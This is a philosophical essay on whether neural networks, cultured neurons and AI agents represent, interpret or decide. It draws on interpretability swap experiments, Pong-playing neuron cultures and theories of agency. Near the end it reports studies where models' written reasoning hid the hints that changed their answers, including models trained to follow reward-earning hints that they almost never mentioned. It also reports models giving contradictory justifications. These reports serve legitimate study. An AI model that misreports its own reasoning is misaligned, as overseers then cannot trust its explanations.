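In the 1980s, the philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to use functions to explain how a state could be wrong about something even if nobody interprets it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, and a heart that stops has failed even if nobody is watching. According to Dretske, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it can acquire that function when learning puts it to use because of what it indicates. Millikan focused instead on whatever uses the state. On her account, a state represents the condition that had to hold for earlier uses of such states to succeed in the normal way.

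Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere this takes them downwards, away from oxygen that would harm them. The magnets indicate the direction of the magnetic field, but the bacteria benefit only if that direction leads to water with little oxygen. In a bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere, the magnet pulls towards the surface. On Millikan's account it then misrepresents where the safe water is, but if it represents only the direction of the field, it is still correct.

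Suppose engineers trained the cat flap's unit on pictures that people had labelled "cat" or "not cat". The weights have their current values because those values brought the outputs closer to the labels. On either account, the output plausibly has the function of tracking cats, so an output of 0.9 for a fox would be an error even if nobody noticed it.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply theories of this kind to artificial intelligence. In their main example, an imaginary network called SmartCredit takes about 100,000 numbers describing Lucie and produces a credit score of 550, and the bank denies her a mortgage because of it. She asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank tells her about the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections. This doesn't answer her question, because with different training data the same program could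 have estimated political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever argue that content depends on things outside the system, such as its causal history. They also think that existing theories of this kind are too closely fitted to human beings and need adapting.

A network's history may still leave more than one answer to what its output means. Cappelen and Dever say that SmartCredit's programmers scored it against the verdicts of human assessors. Suppose those assessors habitually took 50 points off anyone from Lucie's district, and that SmartCredit gives her 550 when she deserves 600. Her score is exactly right as a prediction of what an assessor would have said, but 50 points too low as a measure of creditworthiness. Training rewarded matching the assessors, but the bank uses the score to judge creditworthiness. A theory based on what training rewarded may therefore give a different answer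 from one based on what the score's users need, and only the second gives Lucie grounds to say that the score is wrong.

States inside a network can also differ in content from its output. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions that networks may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Given a photograph of a husky in snow, a unit that responds to snow is working correctly, but the output "wolf" is wrong because the trainers scored it against the animal. Someone who reports that "the network decided this was a wolf" may describe the label correctly but mislead readers about what led to it.

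People chose the labels and the training data, but that doesn't show that all this meaning is observer-relative, because something can originate with people without depending on what anyone thinks now. If a locksmith made a key for a particular lock, that remains true even if everybody forgets it. Bishop's remark about thermostats shows only that their functions came from people. If facts about training can determine when an output is wrong, the output represents something even when nobody reads it, although those facts may not always determine exactly what it represents.

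### Reading a state and changing it

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) argues that a system understands meanings only if the meanings of its states help explain its behavior, so having meaningful states is not enough. She adds an asterisk to words like "attention" and "learning" when engineers use them in a technical sense. She concludes that language models, including ChatGPT, don't meet her requirement for understanding. In her view, they exploit statistics about where words occur, and these statistics reflect what human writers meant.

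Freiesleben similarly holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if changing or removing the part changes the concept's role in the prediction. He finds little evidence that single units meet both conditions. Units that supposedly stand for a concept often respond to it only weakly.

Researchers often look for information in a network with a probe, a small program that they train to guess some property from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for Spanish text and 0 for anything else, but its only outgoing connection has a weight of 0. A probe could identify Spanish perfectly from that unit, even though its output has no effect on the rest of the network. Similarly, cells in LIP predicted the monkeys' choices well, but silencing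 them in one study made no clear difference to those choices.

Changing a state is a stronger test, particularly if the behaviour changes in the way the state's supposed meaning predicts. Worse answers alone aren't enough, because a network can fail for many reasons.

### Spiders, ants and Spanish

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out tests of this kind on models made by Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. At each position in a text it holds a long list of numbers, its state, which changes from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the parts of the state that dispose the model to produce a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated:

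J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

J is an average over 1,000 prompts, and over current and later positions in the text. It describes how a small change at one layer would typically affect the last layer, which determines the probability of each possible next token. J gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. A state that points strongly in the "spider" direction typically makes the model more likely to produce "spider" at some point, although the model may never do so in the text at hand.

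The researchers could then swap the amounts of two words in the model's internal state. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model's top answer was 8. The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the top answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

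Swapping the unspoken concept, here the animal, took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the number, which suggests that the model used the animal to arrive at the number. If the "ant" direction simply contained a little of the "6" direction, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Another experiment shows why reading a state is weaker evidence than changing it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages, each with four kinds of task. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers could read the name of the language from the model's states about equally often in all four tasks. For a Spanish passage, they then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those states. The model said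 that the language was French, and its choice of author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

The swap showed that "Spanish" affected the answers in only two of the four tasks. Someone who had only read the states might have concluded that it played the same role in all four. The model must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but that information wasn't in the part of the state that the researchers changed.

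Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division with line lengths. Language models track the number of characters in a line because this helps them predict where the line will break. When the model was just continuing one passage, no count appeared in the directions the researchers were reading, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked for the length of a line, the same replacement changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it changed the answer from F to S. The general pattern held across eleven passages.

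The amount of information that can be read from a state is also a poor guide to what affects the network's answer. For 90 prompts with an unspoken middle step, the researchers found the pattern for that step by a different method, then split it into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping them changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from affecting the relevant word directions.

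Titus's criterion is easier to apply to an experiment with countries. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues tried such swaps with sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

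These results count against Titus's conclusion, at least for the tasks where the swaps worked. A system meets her criterion if changes in its states follow the relations between what those states mean, and she considers causal tests of this kind promising. If a state stands for China, that explains why the answers about the capital, language and continent change together. Titus could reply that each direction corresponds to a word rather than a place, and that the answers change together because words like "China" and "Beijing" appear near each other in texts. The experiments can't easily separate these explanations, because most texts correctly place Beijing in China. But people also learn most of what they know about distant places from other people's words, and we don't usually conclude that they know only about the words.

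Many of the swaps failed, and the method covers only concepts with single-token names. Most of the evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic studying Anthropic's own models. However, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights, according to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

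Anthropic's public summary is less cautious than the research. In the summary, Anthropic says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when researchers prevented it from using these states. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model struggled with more complex internal reasoning, which better describes what they tested.

### Networks that resemble brains

Another argument is that brains interpret, some networks closely resemble brains, and so those networks interpret too. Even if brains do interpret, the resemblance may not be of the right kind. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) illustrates this with two clocks that look identical and show the same time. One contains clockwork and the other a microchip, so taking one apart won't show how the other works.

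They argue that research comparing networks with brains is prone to a simple logical error. If a network does what people do, its states should correlate with data from people's brains or behaviour. Researchers find such a correlation and conclude that the network does what people do. This is affirming the consequent, like concluding that someone with a fever must have measles because people with measles have fevers.

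The charge is fair when researchers treat a correlation as proof. But a match can still be evidence, and it is stronger evidence the less often a network with a different mechanism would also match. Two networks trained on similar pictures for the same task might both match the data and still work differently. Suppose a network has a 20 per cent chance of working as the brain does. If it does, it would match the data 90 per cent of the time, and if it has a different mechanism, 60 per cent of the time. Finding a match then raises the chance to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 per cent.

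Guest and Martin also notice that researchers treat a network's successes and failures unequally. When a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, researchers usually suggest changing the network's design or training rather than conclude that it is unlike a human being. That is a reasonable way to improve a network, but a match with human behavior is only weak evidence of resemblance if researchers don't count mismatches against it.

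Swapping states avoids part of this problem because it tests how the network itself works, but it doesn't show that a brain works the same way. Dehaene and colleagues are neuroscientists who helped develop the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many different processes. They see close parallels in the Claude models, but also important differences. For example, the brain keeps information active through signals that loop between areas, and the models largely lack such activity. Gurnee and colleagues likewise don't claim that language models have the architecture the theory ascribes to brains.

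Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping the contents of a mind in this way "remains a dream for neuroscientists". If so, we have better evidence about what some states of a language model do than about many states of a brain. We can therefore argue from the swaps alone that the model represents the passage as Spanish, whether or not anything similar happens in a person who reads it.

### Representing without interpreting

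A car's fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank, and it can be wrong. But it doesn't interpret anything, because it never chooses between possible meanings of the evidence. So even if training gives the cat flap's output a meaning, it doesn't follow that the flap interprets what its camera records.

Some language models come closer to interpreting their data. According to Dehaene and colleagues, when Gurnee and colleagues gave a model ambiguous evidence, the early layers represented the ambiguity, and the word directions in later layers quickly settled on one of the possibilities. This suggests a technical sense of "interpret". A system interprets something if it moves from a state that leaves several readings open to a state that represents one of them, and can then use that reading for different tasks as they arise. We can test for this by swapping one reading for another and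 checking whether the system's later answers change accordingly. The language models interpret in this sense in some of the experiments, but the flap doesn't, because its label always has the same two effects, opening the lock and appearing on the owner's phone.

In the everyday sense, the reading must also mean something to the interpreter. Bishop thinks this requires feeling. Searle may find a joke funny when someone tells it to him in English, but not when he follows the rulebook to produce a suitable reply to the same joke in Chinese. This is a good example of what he lacks in the room, but not all interpretation is like getting a joke. A bored translator may feel nothing about what a contract says and still interpret it.

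Requiring that the reading matter to the interpreter may not help either. A person who mistakes a poisonous toadstool for an edible mushroom may die, whereas a network that has finished training loses nothing by making the same mistake. But the translator may also lose nothing by mistranslating a clause if nobody ever notices.

The translator differs from the network in other ways. She has signed contracts, she knows what it is to owe money, and if a client challenges her reading she can defend it or admit she was wrong. Her interpretation of this contract is part of a much wider ability to deal with what contracts are about. A language model can also produce a defence of its answer, but that isn't good evidence that it has the same ability. Dehaene and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and others in which a language model's description of how it had added two numbers had little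 to do with how it had reached the total.

On the whole-animal view, only a living creature, or something that behaves like one, could have this wider ability. The swap experiments don't refute that, because they test what particular states do while a model produces text. They do show that a network can have states that stand for a language or a country and determine some of its answers. A network that only produces text has few ways besides its answers to show how it interprets those things, though the question becomes harder when engineers give it memory and tools.

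## Networks that are not part of an animal: cultured neurons and AI agents

Bennett and Hacker object to saying "the brain decides" because a brain is only part of an animal and because it can't do the things that show somebody has decided. Both objections apply to LIP and the synapse, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. But neurons in a dish aren't part of an animal, and neither is an AI agent, which is a trained model that runs in a loop with memory and tools so that its outputs act on the world. If these systems don't decide, the reason can't be that an animal decides instead.

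### Neurons that control a paddle

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected living neurons to a simplified version of Pong, an arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They grew single layers of cells on chips covered with electrodes. Some cells came from the cortices of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location and rate depended on the ball's position. Software read the firing elsewhere on the chip and moved the paddle up or down according to which regions were active.

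After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable pulses and the ball set off again in a random direction. The researchers based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, the cultures should come to avoid misses.

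The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen. Both kinds of culture increased their average hits per miss. Three controls didn't improve: chips with no cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. The human cultures started worse than the noise, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. By the end, though, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control. The noise also moved the paddle more than the cultures did, so extra movement can't explain the result. However, the 239 sessions with playing cultures came from only 20 cultures, so the evidence is less broad than it would be if each session had used a different culture.

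A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses, some received no stimulation after either hits or misses, and for others the ball just bounced back after a miss and the game continued. Only the cultures with the usual pulses improved during a session. Kagan and colleagues found no clear improvement from one day to the next, so whatever the cells learned may not have lasted long.

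"In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world" describes the activity of cultured neurons playing Pong as goal-directed, but the cells might improve at the game without aiming at anything. Suppose someone shakes a tray of marbles whenever most of them are outside a marked area, and otherwise leaves the tray alone. The marbles will end up inside the area more often than chance would suggest, though they have no goal. Similarly, the unpredictable pulses that the cells receive after a miss might break up the patterns of firing that lead to misses, while the patterns that lead to hits survive. This would still be learning in a technical sense, since performance improves because of feedback.

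The cells' firing determines whether the paddle goes up or down, so a culture may meet the weak standard of deciding, under which a branch point in swimming counts as a decision. A commitment is harder to find, because the paddle follows the firing from moment to moment and the researchers didn't report anything that corresponds to settling on "up" before the paddle moved.

Nothing in the dish determines that the game is Pong, either, since the same pulses and firing could have controlled a heater. In the monkey, firing in LIP can lead to an eye movement and then a drink, whereas the only consequence that reaches the cultured cells is the next set of pulses.

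### Harder games

Later experiments used organoids, three-dimensional clusters of neurons that resemble parts of a brain. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes researchers using software to train organoids to balance a pole on a moving cart in a simulation. Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* reports that the organoids, which were made from mouse cells and were about the size of peppercorns, soon lost the skill. The university says that every infant has to solve a similar problem to become a toddler. The control problem is similar, but an infant usually pulls herself up to reach something she wants.

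The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* reports that the Pong cultures learned faster than artificial networks trained by reward when both had little data. Fast learning is useful to engineers, but a system can learn quickly without deciding anything.

In 2026 the company Cortical Labs, where Kagan works, released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a shooting game set in a maze. According to PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom*, when a demon appears on the left of the screen, electrodes stimulate cells on the left of the chip. If the cells then fire in one pattern, the character shoots, and if they fire in another, he moves. Kagan says that the cells "die a lot" in the game but are learning. The video isn't a controlled experiment, and the software that turns firing into moves may account for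 some of the performance. Replacing the cells with random noise, as in the Pong study, would show how much the software contributes.

### The word "sentience"

The Pong paper's title was more controversial than its results. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty scientists objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) that such terms misrepresented the findings. Earlier, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) had welcomed the research but called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

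Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, answered that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. In their field, they say, "surprise" is a measure of how improbable an input is, and "beliefs" are probability distributions. They suggest that papers include glossaries and that scientists eventually agree on standard definitions.

A technical sense is legitimate if scientists keep to it, so this is a reasonable defence of "surprise", which the researchers approximated by measuring how variable the firing was. It is a weaker defence of "sentience". If the title had used the definition instead of the word, it would have been "neurons learn and respond adaptively to stimulation", which is true but would have attracted less attention. The reply also says that defining terms this way supports projects that test theories of consciousness.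 But if "sentience" means only adaptive responsiveness, it's unclear why finding it would reveal much about consciousness.

Kagan also told a journalist that he wanted to get the cells "drunk" on ethanol to see whether they played worse, "just as when people drink". The experiment makes sense, because ethanol may well disrupt firing in a dish. But a drunk person also misjudges how well he is playing, and nothing in the paper suggests that the cells judge their own play at all.

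### Is a dish of neurons part of anything?

van Till and Bunnik (2024), in *The End of Personification*, quote Kagan's remark about ethanol as an example of the mereological fallacy. They argue that researchers portrayed the cells as subjects that can play games and figure things out, when all the cells did was react in measurable ways. They recommend that scientists stop saying that neurons talk to each other, play or learn.

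Someone who says that a brain decides may be overlooking the animal it belongs to, but a culture of neurons doesn't belong to an animal, so any problem with saying that it decides must be a different one. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* makes this point about organoids, saying that the whole being "is *just* the organoid". One could reply that neurons belong in an animal even when they are in a dish. But the mouse cells had been in an embryo and the human cells had grown from stem cells in a laboratory, and nobody thinks that this difference makes one culture a better candidate for playing Pong than the other.

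The stronger part of van Till and Bunnik's argument is about behaviour. Cells can react without intending to perform a task or understanding how to do it, and a culture has no body with which to show intention or understanding. This objection does not depend on the distinction between parts and wholes. It works better against "play" and "figure out" than against "learn", which neuroscientists have long used for lasting changes in a circuit's response.

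In *Human Brain Organoids and the Mereological Fallacy*, Owen, Hight and Hudetz (2025) reach a different conclusion about consciousness, arguing that whether it is a fallacy to call an organoid conscious depends on what consciousness is. On J. J. C. Smart's identity theory, conscious states are brain processes, so an organoid with the right processes would be conscious and saying so would not be a fallacy. On a view derived from Aristotle, consciousness is a capacity that a subject exercises by using neural processes, so the answer depends on whether an organoid is a subject.

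In Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* (2025), Owen discusses the article with an interviewer, who understands the second view as excluding organoids because they are "just a part, and not a whole human". Owen calls this a good recap, but his own explanation depends on whether the organoid is a subject, which is a different test. He also says that laboratory animals are conscious subjects, so a subject doesn't have to be human. Being whole isn't enough either, since a stone is whole but isn't a subject.

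Owen thinks that the Pong cultures probably learned only as an algorithm learns that he likes ski videos, or as a grapevine learns to grow up a trellis. Still, he thinks we should worry more about consciousness in organoids than in AI, because organoids have more in common with our brains. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, observe that most organoids have no sensory input or motor output. This matters a great deal if the question is about deciding rather than feeling, and AI agents may then be stronger candidates than organoids because they do much more, even though they contain no neurons.

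### What is the whole in an AI agent?

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a quiet hotel in Lisbon for under 120 euros a night. A language model turns the request into a search, reads the results, writes notes to a file, compares three hotels and books one with the customer's card. The customer tells a friend that the AI decided on the Hotel Aurora, but it isn't obvious what "the AI" refers to.

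The model's weights are also in use in thousands of other conversations, and in one of them the model may be recommending a different hotel to a customer with the same budget. If she means that the weights decided on the Aurora, she would then have to say that they also decided against it.

She could mean the copy of the model that was running at the time. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2025) considers candidates of this kind for what a user is talking to. The hardware is a poor candidate, because a company may run different parts of a conversation on different machines. He favours something tied to the conversation, which he calls a thread. He also says a system has "quasi-beliefs" if we can interpret its behaviour as showing beliefs, whether or not it has real ones.

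The customer may instead have in mind the character that the agent presents. If the company has instructed the model to be Rosa, an adviser who loves old buildings, Rosa's taste affects which hotel the agent books. But that may not mean that Rosa decides, since Elizabeth Bennet refuses Mr Collins in *Pride and Prejudice* because Jane Austen decided that she would. Philosophers disagree about whether characters like Rosa could have minds. Khadangi (2026) reports in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* that Keeling and Street defend the idea, while Simon argues that any experience in such a system would belong to the underlying computation and not automatically to the character.

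One way to choose between these candidates for what decides is to ask what carries the commitment. Suppose the agent writes "Aurora chosen, book after customer confirms" in its notes, and overnight the company replaces the model with a newer one. In the morning the new model reads the note and makes the booking, so the commitment has survived the change of weights. If someone deletes the note instead, the original model may start again and choose another hotel. The best candidate here is the model together with its memory and tools. When a model compares options and picks one within a single reply, the thread may be enough.

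A decision can outlast the thing that worked it out, though this may seem strange. For example, a council can carry out a decision after every councillor who voted for it has retired, and people still readily say that the council decided.

### Adding up the parts

Khadangi, writing about consciousness, warns against assuming that such an arrangement is a single thing. His example is the sentence "The AI is afraid that it will be shut down". He says that before asking about fear, we should ask which physical process the sentence refers to, when that process begins and ends, and what counts as its continuation. A name and the pronoun "I" make the system look unified, but the unity may exist mainly in what appears on the screen.

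He calls one form of this mistake the Mereological Quantifier Shift:

∀i ∃x I_i(x), therefore ∃x ∀i I_i(x)

The premise means that for each indicator of consciousness, some component satisfies it. The conclusion that one thing satisfies them all doesn't follow, just as it doesn't follow from every pupil having a mother that one woman is the mother of the whole class. An agent might keep its memory in a database, plan in one call to a model and check its work in another. Each component could satisfy a different indicator without anything satisfying all of them.

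Bennett and Hacker's fallacy is to ascribe to a part something that is true of the whole, while Khadangi's is to ascribe things that are true of various parts to a whole that nobody has shown to exist. An AI agent is not part of an animal, but it may not be enough of a whole to have such attributes itself.

The same shift could lead someone to say that an agent decides. A search tool supplies the options, the model scores them in one call, ordinary code picks the option with the highest score, and a payment service carries out the choice. Each thing that deciding requires is somewhere in the system, including the desire for a quiet room if we count the customer as part of the system.

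But an invalid inference can have a true conclusion. Several areas of a monkey's brain seem to share the work of judging moving dots, and the monkey still decides, so dividing the work between components doesn't rule out deciding. The components must be organised so that one component's result constrains the others. If the payment service can book a hotel that the scoring rejected, the agent is a set of separate programs that hasn't made a decision. It is reasonable to treat the agent as one system if the search, the notes and the payment all follow the choice, and a new fact about the hotel changes all of them.

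Khadangi asks for more than this. He proposes that a candidate for consciousness is a continuing physical process that makes its own distinctions, meets later situations under conditions that those distinctions partly produced, and can't hand over those consequences to a copy. A process still qualifies if it is suspended and resumed, but not if it is rebuilt from a stored record after the physical chain has broken. In tests on several models with public weights, he found that forcing a distinction had lasting effects on the model's behavior, and that an original and its copy behaved identically when the randomness was the same. He says that these tests give no evidence that the models are conscious.

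This requirement seems too strict for deciding. If a company rebuilds the hotel agent from its notes after a power cut, the booking goes ahead as it would have after an ordinary pause. Whether the same subject survived might matter if the agent could suffer, but it doesn't affect which hotel the agent chose or why.

### Does an agent behave like a human being?

In section 360 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein applied to machines his remark about living human beings and what behaves like them. He wrote that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think, but that we also say it of dolls. He wasn't suggesting that dolls think. Children who say that a doll is thinking borrow the word from its use for people.

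The question is whether we are only pretending when we say that an agent looks for something or thinks something, as we are when we say it of a doll. Bennett and Hacker's little girl shows that she thinks the cat is under the sofa by toddling over to look. Suppose an agent looks for a report in the folder where it saved it, finds the folder empty, searches two others and tells the user that somebody may have moved the file. The agent doesn't walk anywhere, but that is not a serious objection to comparing its search with hers. In *Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …*, Hacker asks what it makes sense to say of a thing, and it makes sense to say that the agent looked in the wrong folder, without the pretence that such talk about a doll requires.

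The resemblance is even closer for deciding. An AI agent can go back and forth between two hotels, announce a choice, act on it and turn down the alternative. A dish of neurons does none of these things. The objection based on behaviour is therefore very strong against the dish, but it needs something more to exclude the agent.

According to *The Brain, the Mind, and the Mereological Fallacy* (TIBORUSHBROOKE3, 2025), a report of a talk to a philosophy society, Hacker thinks we should ask what must be true of an animal for it to have a mind, and he answers that it must have the abilities to know, think and will that are distinctive of animals that use language. A language model uses language, at least in some sense, but it isn't an animal. In *Wittgenstein: On Human Nature* (1997), however, Hacker allowed that even a manufactured being might count as a living creature if it acted much as we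 do and showed desire, emotion, pleasure and suffering as well as thought, though he thought it would then no longer be a machine.

On this standard, the objection to the AI agent is that it has no life of its own. It doesn't need a hotel, and it does nothing until someone starts it. These are real differences from the girl, who wants the cat, but it is less clear that deciding depends on them. A travel agent who is bored by her job and will never see Lisbon still decides which hotel to book for a customer. Hacker can reply that she is a creature who cares about other things, and that "decides" gets its meaning from lives like hers. That reply relies on the same prior judgement about kinds of thing that his argument needed for the paralysed patient, and the AI agent challenges that judgement much more than a brain does.

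Khadangi offers a separate reason for caution, which doesn't depend on what words mean. Language models learn from human writing, so a model may produce the words of someone who has thought a matter over without having done so itself. If a system that compares two hotels says "On balance, I prefer the quieter one" 30 per cent of the time, and a system that compares nothing says it 1 per cent of the time, the sentence is strong evidence of a comparison, because the ratio is 30 to 1. If training on human writing raises the second figure to 20 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1, and the sentence is very weak evidence.

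This applies mainly to words. Finding a lost file in an unfamiliar set of folders is harder to explain as repetition of what people have written, because nobody has written about those folders.

### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a conversational model as playing a character. On their view, a model's statement that it wants something is what such a character would say. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the user asks the model to think of an object, the model replies that it has one in mind, and after some questions it names the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who changed the object would be cheating, but the model wasn't, because it hadn't settled on one when it replied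 that it had.

The example matters for "decides" because the model announced a commitment that didn't exist. But it doesn't show that no model can have one. An agent could write the object in a hidden note before the first question and check its answers against the note. Researchers could also look for a chosen object in a model's internal state and swap it for another to see whether the later answers change. Results may vary between systems, so "it is only role play" can be a finding about a particular case, but it isn't a general reason to ignore what agents do.

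Someone playing a part sometimes does what the character does. An actor who plays a surgeon doesn't operate on anybody, but an actor who plays a chess champion and makes good moves against a real opponent is playing chess. If the agent books the hotel as Rosa, the customer's card is still charged. Shanahan and his co-authors recognise that an agent playing a dangerous character can do real harm.

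Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the language of pretence. They argue that systems like ChatGPT literally understand, believe, know, want and intend, though they set consciousness aside. They start from plain descriptions of what the systems do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from theories of mind or the details of computation. From these descriptions, they argue that whatever answers a question knows something, whatever knows something has beliefs, and whatever acts has intentions. When critics list abilities they say the systems lack, Cappelen and Dever reply that some humans lack them too, or that the systems do have them.

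Cappelen and Dever's starting point is sensible, since we describe one another this way without first settling on a theory of mind. The connections they draw, such as the step from "answers" to "knows", are less secure. A recorded message answers the question "When do you close?" without knowing anything, and a ticket machine sells tickets without intending to. Cappelen and Dever could say that these aren't really answers or actions. But then they would need to explain what makes the model's outputs real answers, and the obvious explanation is that the model can deal with a huge range of questions, follow up its answers and correct them. The argument would then rest mostly on these abilities, and the step from "answers" to "knows" would add little.

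In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have internal representations according to each of the main philosophical theories of representation. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. Their position is better supported than either the view that language models fully have beliefs and desires or the view that they only role-play having them. The further evidence needed is whether an agent's choices are consistent from one situation to another.

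### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for what they do when it comes from a process that responds to reasons. The process must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and must react to at least some of them. This test is also useful for judging whether an agent decides, even if nobody wants to blame it.

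We could test the hotel agent by adding a relevant fact, such as that the customer's flight lands at midnight, which should make it prefer a hotel with a night porter. We could also change something irrelevant, such as the order in which the search lists the hotels, which should not change its choice. Finally, we could combine considerations that the agent is unlikely to have encountered together. A thermostat passes only the first kind of test, and only for temperature. The Pong cultures improved with only one of the three kinds of feedback, and there was no way to tell them that a miss no longer mattered.

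An agent that passed would be choosing in a way that depends on the reasons for and against each hotel. We would still want to know whether the reasons it gives are the ones that affected its choice. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers have compared this reasoning with what affected the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A, or hidden data that contained the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on questions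 where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of these experiments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", without planting any hints. For some pairs, a model consistently answered "yes" to both questions and wrote a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't have produced the model's answer. Such pairs made up 13 per cent of the total for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

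The two sets of figures are compatible, since a model may rarely contradict itself and still leave out a planted influence. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the exact rates matter less than the kinds of failure. The language swaps by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such failures can arise when a model's reports and its behavior depend on different parts of its state, since the model named the wrong language but kept writing in the right one.

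These studies count against taking a model's explanation at face value, but they don't show that the model wasn't responding to reasons. A professor's opinion is quite a good reason for choosing an answer, and a student who relied on it without saying so would have made a decision and given a misleading account of it.

People give such accounts too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described a stall where shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they were chosen by 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of shoppers. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had any effect when the researchers asked. Nobody takes this mistake about their reasons as evidence that the shoppers didn't choose. The split-brain patients who explained what their left hands were doing made a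 more dramatic mistake of the same kind.

So an inaccurate explanation can't by itself show that an agent didn't decide, unless it shows the same about the shoppers. But a person's explanation often also affects what happens later. Someone who says she chose a pair because it was softer has given others a reason to expect her to prefer soft stockings next week, and if she then picks a rough pair, they can ask her why. She may hold herself to what she said even if it wasn't true when she said it. Researchers could test for this in agents by letting one explain that it chose the Aurora because it was quiet, and later offering it a quieter hotel at the same price. Within the same conversation, the agent can still read its earlier explanation and may well follow it. In a new conversation without the notes, only the weights connect the two choices, and they contain no record of the first.
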